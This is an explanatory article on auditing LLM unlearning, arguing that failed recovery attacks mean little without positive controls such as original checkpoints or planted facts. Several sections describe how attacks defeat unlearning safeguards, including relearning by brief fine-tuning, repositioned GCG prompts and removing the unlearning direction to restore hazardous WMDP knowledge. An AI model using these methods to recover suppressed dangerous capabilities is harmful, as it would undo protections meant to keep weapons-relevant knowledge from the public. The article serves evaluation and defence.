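# Positive controls for unlearning audits: how often a recovery attack would find knowledge that is still there

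## Why a failed recovery attempt needs a control

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Developers of large language models want it because they train on more text than anyone could vet, so a model may reveal a private person's details, reproduce a copyrighted novel, or help somebody build a weapon. The cleanest remedy would be to delete the unwanted text and retrain from scratch, but that is usually too expensive for a large model. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

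The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. A model trained in the same way on the retain set alone is called the retrained reference, and it is the strictest standard in the field. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact when it produces the same distribution of weights as retraining without the forget set, across all the randomness in both procedures. Matching the retrained reference's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet that definition. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also uses retraining on the retain set as its benchmark for a correct result.

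This scheme works badly for hazardous knowledge. A model may learn virology from textbooks, journal papers and forum posts, and as Xu and colleagues note, nobody may know which records a given fact or capability came from. Without a complete forget set, nobody can build the retrained reference model. An auditor can still attack the unlearned model and see whether the knowledge comes back. If no attack succeeds, it is hard to judge how strongly that null result supports the claim that the knowledge is gone.

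### Removing knowledge and suppressing it

A model that gives no answer may have lost the fact, or it may hold the fact in its weights and fail to bring it out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the difference exact with the founding date of the World Health Organization. The organisation dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which the true answer was 1949 and the model's training text reflected that. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. They may differ by chance, because training is random, but nobody could work out the year from them. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. Removal is complete when

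I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition only suits facts that a person could not guess from general knowledge, which is why the example pits 1948 against 1949 and not against some absurd date.

Suppression stops the output but leaves the information in the weights, where a change of prompt or a little further training may bring it out again. Suppression and removal look the same to an ordinary user, and they can look the same on a benchmark. *Erased, but Not Gone* found that unlearned models can combine low accuracy on the forget set with good accuracy on the retain set while much of the forgotten information remains recoverable from their internal representations. Suppression may be good enough for a developer who worries about embarrassing outputs, but it is a poor safeguard against someone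 who has the weights and a few days to work on them.

### Extraction and relearning

A recovery attack tries to get the removed knowledge back out of a model. Extraction attacks do this without changing the weights, using prompts, optimised inputs or the model's internal activations. The simplest is to rephrase the question. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which simply paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. A model that fails on one wording but succeeds on another never lost the fact. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) also found that straightforward prompting can defeat some unlearning methods.

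A relearning attack changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it briefly (training it a little further on a small dataset), then checks whether knowledge has returned beyond what the fine-tuning data taught. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets pairs major events of the twentieth century with the years in which they happened, and is split at random into five parts. After the model has unlearned all five, the attacker fine-tunes it on four (628 items) and tests it on the fifth (157 items). Learning the year of one event should teach nothing about the year of another, so if the model now gets the fifth part right, the years must have been in the weights all along and the fine-tuning only undid whatever was hiding them. On this and their other datasets of knowledge from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before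 unlearning, for every unlearning method they tried that did little damage to other abilities.

### A test that stands in for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has become the usual benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge. It is a set of multiple-choice questions by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material but leave out the material itself, which nobody wants to publish. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The first version had 4,157 questions. The version described in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, has 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

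Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on their benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine that knowledge. The first claim assumes that a low score reflects what is in the weights, which is in doubt after unlearning. Their unlearning method, CUT, lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, but the score would have dropped just as much if CUT had only suppressed the knowledge.

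Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from a model's internal activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to the prompt. GCG extracted the answers to the sampled questions from the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, in under 50 steps, but it still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. They took these results as signs that the method had done more than mask the knowledge.

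Later that year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) revisited the question in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using Zephyr-7B and RMU, the method that succeeded CUT. GCG and probing had again failed to recover the knowledge. The unlearned model scored 29.9% on the biology questions, down from 64.4% before unlearning. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples from the retain set, which by construction does not contain the hazardous material, it scored 61.6%. Ten examples of unrelated text cannot have taught the model several hundred answers about dangerous biology, so the knowledge was still there and the earlier attacks had missed it.

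### An audit as a diagnostic test

Medicine has long dealt with tests that miss things, and its terms apply here with little change. The condition is the presence of the knowledge in the model. The test is the attack battery, the full set of attacks an audit runs. The battery gives a positive if at least one attack succeeds and a null if none does. Since the knowledge may be present or absent with either result, there are four possible cases.

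| | Knowledge present | Knowledge absent |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack succeeds** | Correct detection | False positive |
| **Every attack fails** | False negative | Correct null |

The rates come from reading down the columns:

- Detection power is the share of models holding the knowledge on which the battery succeeds. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- The false-negative rate is one minus detection power, the share of those same models that the battery misses.
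- The false-positive rate is the share of models without the knowledge on which the battery succeeds anyway. One minus this rate is what medical writers call specificity.

An auditor who tests 50 models with the knowledge and 50 without has chosen those numbers, so the fraction of nulls in the table that are correct depends partly on that choice. For this reason, the commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* warns against adding up the rows of such a table at all. Judging one particular model from the column rates takes a further step, using the likelihood ratio below.

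The auditor also has to decide in advance what score counts as a successful recovery, and both error rates depend on that threshold. On 1,273 four-option questions, guessing gives a score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of cases, so the RMU model's 29.9% is more than luck. But that score does not prove hazardous knowledge, because a model that never saw the hazardous material might reach it from general biology or from clues in the wording of the options.

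To fill in the columns, the auditor needs models whose contents are known. Laboratory scientists call such known cases controls. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that helps them resist antibiotics. Along with the new compounds, the plate includes an antibiotic that is certain to block biofilm completely and some wells with no compound. If biofilm grows despite the antibiotic, or fails to grow in the untreated wells, something is wrong with the assay and the results for the new compounds may be unreliable. In the second case, a compound that seemed to work may have done nothing.

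In an unlearning audit, the positive control is a model known by construction to hold the knowledge, so the attack should succeed on it. The attack's success rate on such models is its detection power. Its success rate on negative controls, which are models known by construction never to have held the knowledge, is its false-positive rate. False positives can occur because a relearning attack trains the model and may teach it the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that even an optimised prompt can supply the model with answers.

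### Two audits with the same result

Suppose two teams each audit an unlearned model, and both report that no attack recovered the hazardous knowledge. The first team's set of attacks succeeds on 95% of models that hold such knowledge, and the second team's succeeds on 20%. Both sets have a false-positive rate of 5%, so each correctly finds nothing in 95% of models without the knowledge. (All these numbers are invented.)

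Suppose that 100 of 200 models still hold the knowledge and 100 do not. The strong battery returns a null on 5 of the models that hold the knowledge and 95 of those that don't, so 5 of its 100 nulls are wrong. The weak battery returns a null on 80 of the models that hold the knowledge and 95 of those that don't, so 80 of its 175 nulls are wrong. A null from the weak battery therefore lowers the chance that a model still holds the knowledge only from 50% to 46%.

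The likelihood ratio says the same thing without fixing the mix of models. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as the probability of a given test result in people who have the disease divided by the probability of that result in people who do not. For a null result it is

likelihood ratio of a null = false-negative rate ÷ (1 − false-positive rate).

The ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053, for the strong battery and 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.842, for the weak one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after a null result. A prior probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so a null from the strong battery gives odds of 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. A null from the weak battery gives odds of 4 × 0.842 = 3.37, or 77%.

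| Probability that the knowledge is present, before the audit | After a null from the 95% battery | After a null from the 20% battery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 46% |
| 80% | 17% | 77% |
| 90% | 32% | 88% |

The 90% prior in the bottom row is plausible. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy for every method they tested on pretraining knowledge, and a new method should probably get a similar prior unless there is a specific reason to trust it more. With that prior, even if the 95% battery recovers nothing, there is about a one in three chance that the knowledge is still there.

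According to Deeks and Altman, a likelihood ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence for ruling a disease out in most medical settings. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a battery of recovery attacks needs a detection power above 90.5% to reach a ratio that low. In their example, 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, against 1.4% of people without the disease. Such a history is strong evidence for the disease, but its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.73 and is only weak evidence against it, because most patients with the disease had smoked less.

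The false-positive rate matters less for interpreting a null. A rate of 30% for the strong battery would raise the ratio only from 0.053 to 0.071. But a rate of 20% for the weak battery would make a null uninformative, because the attacks would succeed equally often with and without the knowledge and the ratio would be exactly 1.

A failed search is evidence of absence to the degree that the search would have succeeded if the knowledge were there, so the null from the 95% battery is good evidence that the knowledge is gone. The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong if taken literally, but it is right as a warning about the 20% battery. Alderson (2004), in a paper of the same title, applied it to clinical trials that researchers call "negative" when they may have been too small to exclude an important difference.

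For a real attack battery, somebody has to measure the detection rate, the 95% or the 20%, by running the same battery on models that hold the knowledge. These can be the model before unlearning, models trained on invented facts, or models that hide the knowledge or keep only part of it. Even then, the measured rate may not apply to the model under audit. GCG drew the answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but attacks of that kind failed against unlearned models that still held the knowledge. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, deliberately suppressed the answers in 45 test cases, and their full battery of screening tests missed the knowledge in 12 of them. So an auditor with a null result has to check both the battery's detection rate and whether that rate can be trusted for the model under audit.

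## The original checkpoint as a positive control

The developer's original checkpoint is the easiest model on which to measure an attack battery. It has the knowledge, and anyone with access can confirm this by asking it the questions. The auditor runs the attack on both this checkpoint and the unlearned model, using the same questions, prompts and training budget, and compares the results.

If the attack fails on the original checkpoint, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. The fine-tuning script may have a bug, the learning rate may be so high that it ruins any model, or the questions may be too hard for every version of the model. Success on the original rules out these explanations and gives the highest score the attack is likely to reach, because unlearning removes or hides knowledge and does not add any.

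That ceiling is the original's score after the attack, and its score before the attack can be far lower. In *PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning personal information, the original reproduced 14.53% of the personal details on direct questioning and 60.60% after a short fine-tuning. Models unlearned with NPO, which trains a model to treat the forget set as a collection of bad answers, reached 57% to 58% after the same fine-tuning. Next to 14.53% those figures look absurd, as if unlearning had quadrupled what the model knew. Next to 60.60% they make sense: the attack got nearly as much out of the unlearned models as out of one that had never unlearned anything. (Two other methods in the study got ten passes through the fine-tuning data where the original got three, so their scores are harder to compare.)

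### An attack can pass this control and still miss

An attack can succeed on the original checkpoint without being able to recover hidden knowledge, because nothing in that checkpoint has been hidden. One of the attacks Łucki and colleagues tested, the Logit Lens, treats the activations between a model's layers as if they were the final output and picks whichever of the options A to D scores highest. On the original Zephyr-7B, it scored 66.2% on the biology questions, slightly more than the 64.4% the model got by answering normally. On the same model after RMU, it scored 31.8%. Yet fine-tuning brought the RMU model back to 62.4%, so most of the knowledge was still there. An auditor who estimated the Logit Lens's detection power from the original would have put it near 100%.

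GCG, the automated prompt search, failed in a similar way. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model to push its activations towards a random vector when the text is hazardous. Ordinary GCG adds its text after the question, when the model has already detected the topic and its activations are scrambled. Łucki and colleagues put the text before the question and changed what the search optimised, and the RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, though Feng and colleagues suspect that the prompt itself supplied some of those answers. The original checkpoint doesn't scramble its activations, so no number of trials on it would have exposed this weakness in ordinary GCG.

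Each audit also has only one original checkpoint, so a successful attack on it is one success in one trial, which is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

### Deeb and Roger's relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024) built a comparison with the original checkpoint into their score. Their test, which they call retraining on T, is the relearning attack they ran on the years of historical events. The attacker fine-tunes on T, which is four fifths of the facts, and must recover V, the remaining fifth.

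1. Unlearn T and V together, using plain sentences that state the facts.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, now written as multiple-choice questions, and measure its accuracy on V.
3. Give the original the same fine-tuning on T and measure its accuracy on V.
4. Divide the accuracy from step 2 by the accuracy from step 3.

In symbols, with U for the unlearned model, O for the original and A for the fine-tuning attack,

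recovery rate = accuracy on V of A(U) ÷ accuracy on V of A(O).

The attack works because unlearning acted on T and V together. If the model has learned to suppress this kind of fact in general, training on T may undo that suppression and bring V back too.

The facts have to be chosen carefully because the original WMDP benchmark contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. An attacker who trained on one of them would also teach the model the other. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions by keyword and near-duplicates by text similarity, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, a set they call WMDP-Deduped. They set the filter so strictly that most of the questions it removed were fine.

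The test fine-tunes at six learning rates for six epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and keeps the best of the 36 results on V. Picking the best result will raise any model's score slightly through luck. Putting the original through the same procedure raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rates were above 88% for methods that lowered the model's retain accuracy by no more than 5%. The tests used two splits of 157 questions, so Deeb and Roger put the sampling error of each accuracy at up to 5.5 points. If the original model scores around 65%, an 88% recovery rate is uncertain by about 11 points either way, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions. The rates were much lower for two of the three methods on random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning,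 so the 88% figure doesn't apply to facts learned that way.

They also tried the test on RepNoise, a technique for making a model hard to fine-tune. After a wider search over learning rates and epochs than they used elsewhere, the RepNoise model scored as well as the fine-tuned original. The original's score gave them a target, but it couldn't show how wide the search had to be, because the original doesn't resist fine-tuning.

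### Correcting for guesses

A recovery rate computed this way does not fall to zero even when the model knows nothing. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy, which is a recovery rate of 39% if the original gets 64.4%. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B gets 29.9%, a recovery rate of 46%, before any attack.

The usual fix is to assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share k of the questions, it gets all of those right and a quarter of the rest:

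accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.25, and so k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

Feng and colleagues quote three of the four Zephyr figures below. The one for ten examples comes from Łucki and colleagues directly.

| Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions | Accuracy | Known share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 53% |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 7% |
| After RMU, then fine-tuning on five examples | 62.4% | 50% |
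| After RMU, then fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 49% |

Feng and colleagues describe the five examples as coming from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues' table lists the 62.4% under examples from the forget set. Those examples could in principle teach the model something relevant, though ten retain-set examples did almost as well.

After correcting for chance, the attack recovered about 95% of what the original knew (37.4 of 39.4 points above chance). The true figure may be a little lower, because Łucki and colleagues didn't fine-tune the original, and doing so might have raised its score too. The correction matters more for weaker recoveries. If an original scores 65%, a raw recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57.2%, and that score's margin over chance is 80% of the original's.

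The assumption behind the correction is crude, because a model with a general grasp of biology may be able to rule out two options without knowing the answer. If it could always do that, a score of 64.4% would mean it knew only 29% of the answers. So 53% is probably an upper estimate of the share it firmly knows.

### What newer methods have done to the result

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute it to the amount of collateral damage that Deeb and Roger allowed. When they unlearned "The capital of France is Paris" from a model, the update also acted on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The update mostly broke general machinery that both facts share, which an attacker repairs by fine-tuning on other facts of the same kind. In 50 unlearning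 runs, the attack undid only the unlearning that came after the model's loss on the retain data had risen by 0.1%. Their method, CIR, removes the directions common to many texts from the model's activations and gradients before it changes any weights.

Two other papers address the same weakness. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes KUnBR, which takes the layers that seem to hold most of the knowledge, moves them from the unlearned model back into the original, and unlearns them there, where no other altered layer can mask what is left. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step called MCU, which steers the unlearning into directions along which the model's activations vary little. Both studies retrain 8-billion-parameter Llama models on T. The last column below gives scores after the guessing correction,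 divided by the original's margin over chance.

| Study | Method | After unlearning | After the attack | Share of the original's knowledge back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, WMDP-Deduped, original 65.6% | RMU | 29.9% | 64.9% | 98% |
| | KUnBR | 29.2% | 38.8% | 34% |
| Xiao and colleagues, WMDP biology, original 64.0% | RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 64% |
| | MLP Breaking (a loss from Sondej and Yang) | 29.9% | 58.8% | 87% |
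| | MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 12% |
| | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 4% |

These shares differ from Deeb and Roger's recovery rates because they use the original's scores from before the attack. Xiao and colleagues leave the original's post-attack score blank, and Guo and colleagues define recovery as the difference between the unlearned model's scores before and after the attack. On the dataset of twentieth-century events, models unlearned with two of the older methods that Guo and colleagues compare score 68.3% after the attack, although the original scored 63.2% without it. Unlearning shouldn't add knowledge, so either noise or the fine-tuning itself raised the score, and we can't tell which without the original's post-attack score.

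Even so, the drop from 87% to 4% is far too big for the denominator to explain. The combination with MCU also barely lowers the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. It looks like real progress, at least against this attack.

Whether the knowledge has gone is harder to say. Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for how much of the unlearning an attack reverses along a given direction:

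reversal ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² n),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, n is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Unlearning in high-variance directions comes undone within a few steps, while low-variance directions need a number of steps proportional to 1/σ². The low score after the attack could therefore mean that MCU destroyed details specific to each fact, or that it hid them where a short attack is too slow to reach. Xiao and colleagues argue that a longer attack wouldn't help, because fine-tuning on other facts gives no consistent push along the low-variance directions. But that shows only that this attack won't restore the facts, which is different from showing that the weights no longer contain them. Running the attack on the original doesn't settle the matter, since all it shows is that the questions are answerable.

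Damage to the model can also distort the comparison. RMU looks much more robust in Xiao and colleagues' results than in Guo and colleagues', but Xiao and colleagues' version also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, and a damaged model may fail to answer for reasons unrelated to unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports an extreme case, where training the model to get the forget set wrong (gradient ascent) had cut Zephyr-7B's general accuracy to 26.3%. The relearning attack raised forget-set accuracy by 16.5 points and general accuracy to 54.5%, so it had partly repaired a broken model. On Llama-3.1-8B, three models that were similarly badly damaged stayed that way and recovered at most 1.2 points. Neither result shows whether the hazardous knowledge was there. An auditor should therefore track general ability through the attack as well as the score on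 the hazardous questions.

### Choosing questions the original can answer

By the estimate above, the original Zephyr-7B didn't know the answers to 47% of the biology questions, or about 600 of the 1,273. No attack can recover an answer that was never in the model, so those questions can't serve as positive controls. Keeping them in pulls every score towards chance and makes the gap between success and failure look smaller than it is. An audit should use only the questions that the original model answers reliably.

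One correct answer isn't enough to show that the model knows the answer. If it knows the answers to 669 questions and guesses on the other 604, it will get about 151 of those right by luck, which is 18% of all its correct answers. A simple way to remove most of these is to ask each question four times, rotating the options so that the correct one appears once at each letter, and to keep only the questions the model gets right every time. Independent guesses pass with probability 1/256, which leaves two or three of the 604. A model that always picks B passes none. Rotation doesn't remove a question whose wording gives the answer away, because the clue moves with the option.

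The questions should be selected using only the original model's answers. If they are instead the ones that the original gets right and the unlearned model gets wrong, the unlearned model starts at 0% by construction. Anything that merely reshuffles its guesses will then lift it to about 25%, which will look like recovery. Łucki and colleagues picked six questions this way, but they avoided the problem by using them to optimise their prompt and then reporting accuracy on the whole benchmark.

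Selection makes the score less precise. If it keeps half of a 157-question split, about 80 questions remain, and the margin of error on a score near 50% grows from roughly 8 points to 11. Selection also skews the test towards facts that the model knew well. If an attack finds these more easily than facts the model half knew, detection power measured on the selected questions will overstate detection power on the rest.

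### Getting hold of the original

Zephyr-7B and the Llama models are public and easy to access, and so is the RMU checkpoint that Łucki and colleagues attacked. Deeb and Roger ask researchers who propose an unlearning method to release their code and the models they applied it to, so that others can test the method. But Xiao and colleagues released no new checkpoints, which they list among "high-risk assets".

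A company that unlearns hazardous knowledge from its own model has a good reason to withhold the original checkpoint, which still contains that knowledge. Any copy made for an audit needs at least as much protection as the original had. The auditor could work on the company's machines, or send the company the attack code and questions and get back the scores. In the second case, the auditor has to trust the company about which checkpoint it ran.

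Losing the original can also weaken the attacks. Łucki and colleagues' strongest attack without fine-tuning, which took the RMU model to 64.7%, compares the activations of the original and unlearned models to find the direction that unlearning added, then removes it. They also developed a version that doesn't need the original. They suggest replacing the original with an equivalent model made by fine-tuning the protections away. That may suit an attacker, but it is circular as a positive control, because such a model exists only if a relearning attack has already succeeded, and the auditor needs the control when every attack has failed.

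This control is also harder to use when the data to be removed is personal. Someone who asks a company to erase their details is unlikely to be satisfied if the company keeps a full copy of the old model for auditors, but if the company deletes that model, it can no longer run the control.

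## Models with planted facts

An auditor can only infer which facts a pretrained model has learned from the answers it gives, so when an attack fails to extract a fact from the original checkpoint, the model may never have learned it.

Auditors can avoid this problem by inventing facts. For example, a researcher can make up a name, draw a birth year at random and train a model on the pair. The model holds the fact because the researcher put it there, and a model that never saw the pair can only get it right by luck. The researcher can repeat this with different facts and models, so the estimate of detection power does not rest on a single checkpoint.

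### Facts that nobody could guess

The best-known planted facts are those of TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It has 20 questions and answers on each of 200 fictitious authors. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them and then unlearns some, such as the 10% of authors in the forget10 split. The benchmark includes official reference models fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, so the researcher has the retrained reference that nobody can build for virology.

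An invented fact may still be guessable. Yang and Yeung found that a model can infer some of TOFU's answers from the facts it keeps about other invented authors. Their own testbed uses nonce facts, which a program generates from a random seed as a subject, a relation and an object. The facts to forget, the facts to keep and the facts that no model ever sees come from different seeds, so knowing one set should not help a model guess another.

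The format of the test also affects how often a model guesses correctly. If birth years come from a span of 60 years, a guess will be right one time in 60 when the model has to write the year out, and one time in four when it chooses between four options.

### Dose, wording and uptake

The dose, or how often the model sees a fact in training, affects how well unlearning works. *Behemoth* (2026), which studies models trained entirely on synthetic data, cites a finding that facts that appear more often in training data are harder to remove by gradient ascent, and that removing them damages the model. An auditor who plants facts at a single dose will learn only about that dose.

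Yang and Yeung plant four facts to forget and four to keep. Each fact appears in three wordings over 200 to 250 training steps, mixed with Wikipedia text at three parts Wikipedia to one part facts. They call this continued pretraining because the model trains on running text rather than on questions and answers.

Each planted fact needs varied wordings, because a model may learn a sentence without learning the fact, and an unlearning method may suppress a sentence without removing the fact. The auditor should also hold back some wordings for testing. Yang and Yeung wrote six families of wordings for planting and four more for evaluation, which they never used in training or unlearning. They kept another six families sealed until the final test and used them only once.

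A common way to grade an unlearned model is to compare its answers with the retrained reference's, using phrasings that appeared in training. Models that passed this test still revealed the facts when tested with held-back wordings. Their loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave the true text, was on average 2.82 nats lower on the facts they should have forgotten than on facts they had never learned. That makes the true text about 17 times as probable as it should have been. Methods that train against particular sentences, such as gradient ascent and NPO, did worst on the held-back wordings, and Yang and Yeung found leftover knowledge in 77% to 87% of the models these methods produced.

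The same effect is starker in models that take images. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested RMU on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes both images and text. On multiple-choice questions with a picture, its accuracy on the forget set fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. On the same kind of question in text alone, it scored 83.9%, against 86.3% before unlearning. An auditor who tested only with pictures would have thought that nearly all the knowledge was gone.

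Before attacking a model, the auditor has to check that it learned the planted facts. In Yang and Yeung's models, the median loss on the planted facts that were meant to stay was 1.20 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 30% for the true text. The loss ranged from 0.24 (79%) to 4.45 (1%). At a loss of 4.45, the model had barely learned the facts, so an attack that failed to find them would have missed little. A planted fact is a reliable positive control only if the model can state it before unlearning. The auditor should either train the model on the fact more until it can, or record how well the model learned each fact.

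### A matched model without the facts

Yang and Yeung also train a second model in the same way, on the same stream of text with the four facts to forget removed. This model still learns the four facts to keep.

The training text includes facts to keep as well as facts to forget, because otherwise an unlearning method could get a perfect result by restoring the weights from before planting. With both kinds planted together, restoring those weights also removes the facts to keep. The restored model's loss on them was 6.6 nats, against 2.4 for the matched reference.

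Training is random, so even a matched reference is only one of many models that the same training could have produced. Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times in one representative case for each model family and compared the copies fact by fact. The 90th percentile of the gap between copies ranged across families from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. In Qwen, the noisiest family, two models could differ by a factor of 18 in the probability they assigned to a fact that neither was trained on. An auditor who compared an unlearned model with a single reference could easily mistake this noise for leftover knowledge.

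The models are small because all of this requires a lot of training. The testbed has nine, from 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in five families: Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2. Using five random seeds for each model gives 45 combinations, which Yang and Yeung call cells. They produced 820 unlearned models in all.

The number of facts that no model ever saw turned out to matter a great deal. To decide whether an unlearned model still holds the planted facts, Yang and Yeung rank its losses on the four forgotten facts together with its losses on some never-taught ones, and check whether the forgotten ones come out suspiciously low. (They first subtract the losses of the base model, the one from before planting.) With four never-taught facts there are 70 equally likely ways for the forgotten four to fall among the eight, so the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/70, or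 0.014. But they were testing up to 20 unlearned models per cell, and the correction for so many tests demands 0.0025. The test could not have flagged a model that remembered everything, and it flagged none of the 820. With 16 never-taught facts the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and the same test flagged 498. (On the planted models before unlearning, it succeeded in all 45 cells.)

The extra facts add almost no work, since no model has to be trained on them. Planting more facts to forget would also have helped, but it would change how much planted material the model is trained on, and so change the model under study.

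### What the auditor plants affects what the auditor finds

Privacy auditors were planting examples in training data before unlearning became popular. They mostly want to know whether a particular text was in the training data, which they infer from the model's outputs. This task, called membership inference, requires less than recovering the content of a fact, but it has the same problem of missed detections.

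Membership inference audits of unlearning usually unlearn some ordinary samples and test whether an attacker can tell them from ordinary samples the model never saw. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, point out that this is hard even before unlearning. A model that has learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews will be confident about reviews it never saw, so the two groups look alike. Their audit, U-LiRA+, plants samples with the wrong label, such as "I love this movie so much!" marked as negative. A model would not learn that label from other reviews, so its confidence in the label depends heavily on whether it trained on the sample.

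U-LiRA+ works as follows:

1. Mislabel a set of samples and split it at random into two halves.
2. Train the model with one half included, then unlearn that half. The model never sees the other half.
3. For each sample, train two groups of extra models, called shadow models. One group learns the sample and then unlearns it, and the other never has it.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the scores that each group gives the sample, and see which distribution better explains the score from the model under audit.

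Du and colleagues report the percentage of unlearned samples that the audit identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the unseen ones. In one test of gradient ascent on OPT-1.3b, a small language model, U-LiRA+ still identified 17.23% after unlearning. The older audit, which used ordinary samples, identified 21.01% before unlearning and 1.63% after, which on its own would suggest that gradient ascent had worked.

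The older audit's detection power was only 21.01% on a model that had certainly trained on the mislabelled samples, a poor result that should have been a warning. Du and colleagues chose mislabelled samples because they are the easiest kind to detect, so a detection rate measured on them is probably too high for ordinary text. An auditor who quoted it as the rate for hazardous knowledge would be overstating the power of the attack.

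Making the planted text as strange as possible does not always help, though. A text that privacy auditors plant is called a canary, and the strangest possible canary is a string of random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared several kinds of canary in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. For each kind they wrote 6,000 canaries, planted a random 3,000 between 1 and 30 times each, and kept the other 3,000 out as a control. The attacker's score for a canary c was

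s(c) = log P(c after fine-tuning) − log P(c before fine-tuning),

which measures how much more probable the text became. The subtraction removes the effect of some texts being more probable than others to begin with.

The best canaries were emails that Gemma wrote itself at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely words. Random tokens were weak unless they appeared 30 times, and they did worst of all when the attacker could see only text that the fine-tuned model had generated. Random tokens seem to have done badly because Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on that has trouble memorising noise. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a smaller Gemma model, it memorised random tokens well enough after ten repetitions for the measure to reach its maximum. The best temperature rose with the size of the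 add-on, from about 0.8–1.0 for the smallest to 2 for the largest.

Different canaries also worked best for different attacks. When the attacker had the first 50 tokens and needed the model to complete the last ten, moderate-temperature canaries worked better than high-temperature ones. A set of planted facts that tests one attack fairly may therefore be a poor test of another in the same battery.

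In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues planted each canary once and added a small amount of noise during training, which limits how much a model can memorise about any single example. They set the threshold for worrying leakage at an attacker catching 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. Only the canaries that Gemma wrote reached this threshold. With any of the older designs, the auditor would have wrongly reported that the noise was enough.

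### The random birthdays

Deeb and Roger's relearning test used three datasets of pretrained knowledge and one of planted facts. They wanted at least one dataset where they could be sure that learning some of the facts would not help with the rest. They fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years, such as Aidan Li, born in 1965. They then unlearned the birth years and ran the same relearning test as for the historical events.

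They also ran the attack on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. The best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Luck could explain most of the difference, because the procedure keeps the best of many noisy results. The facts therefore do seem to be independent of each other.

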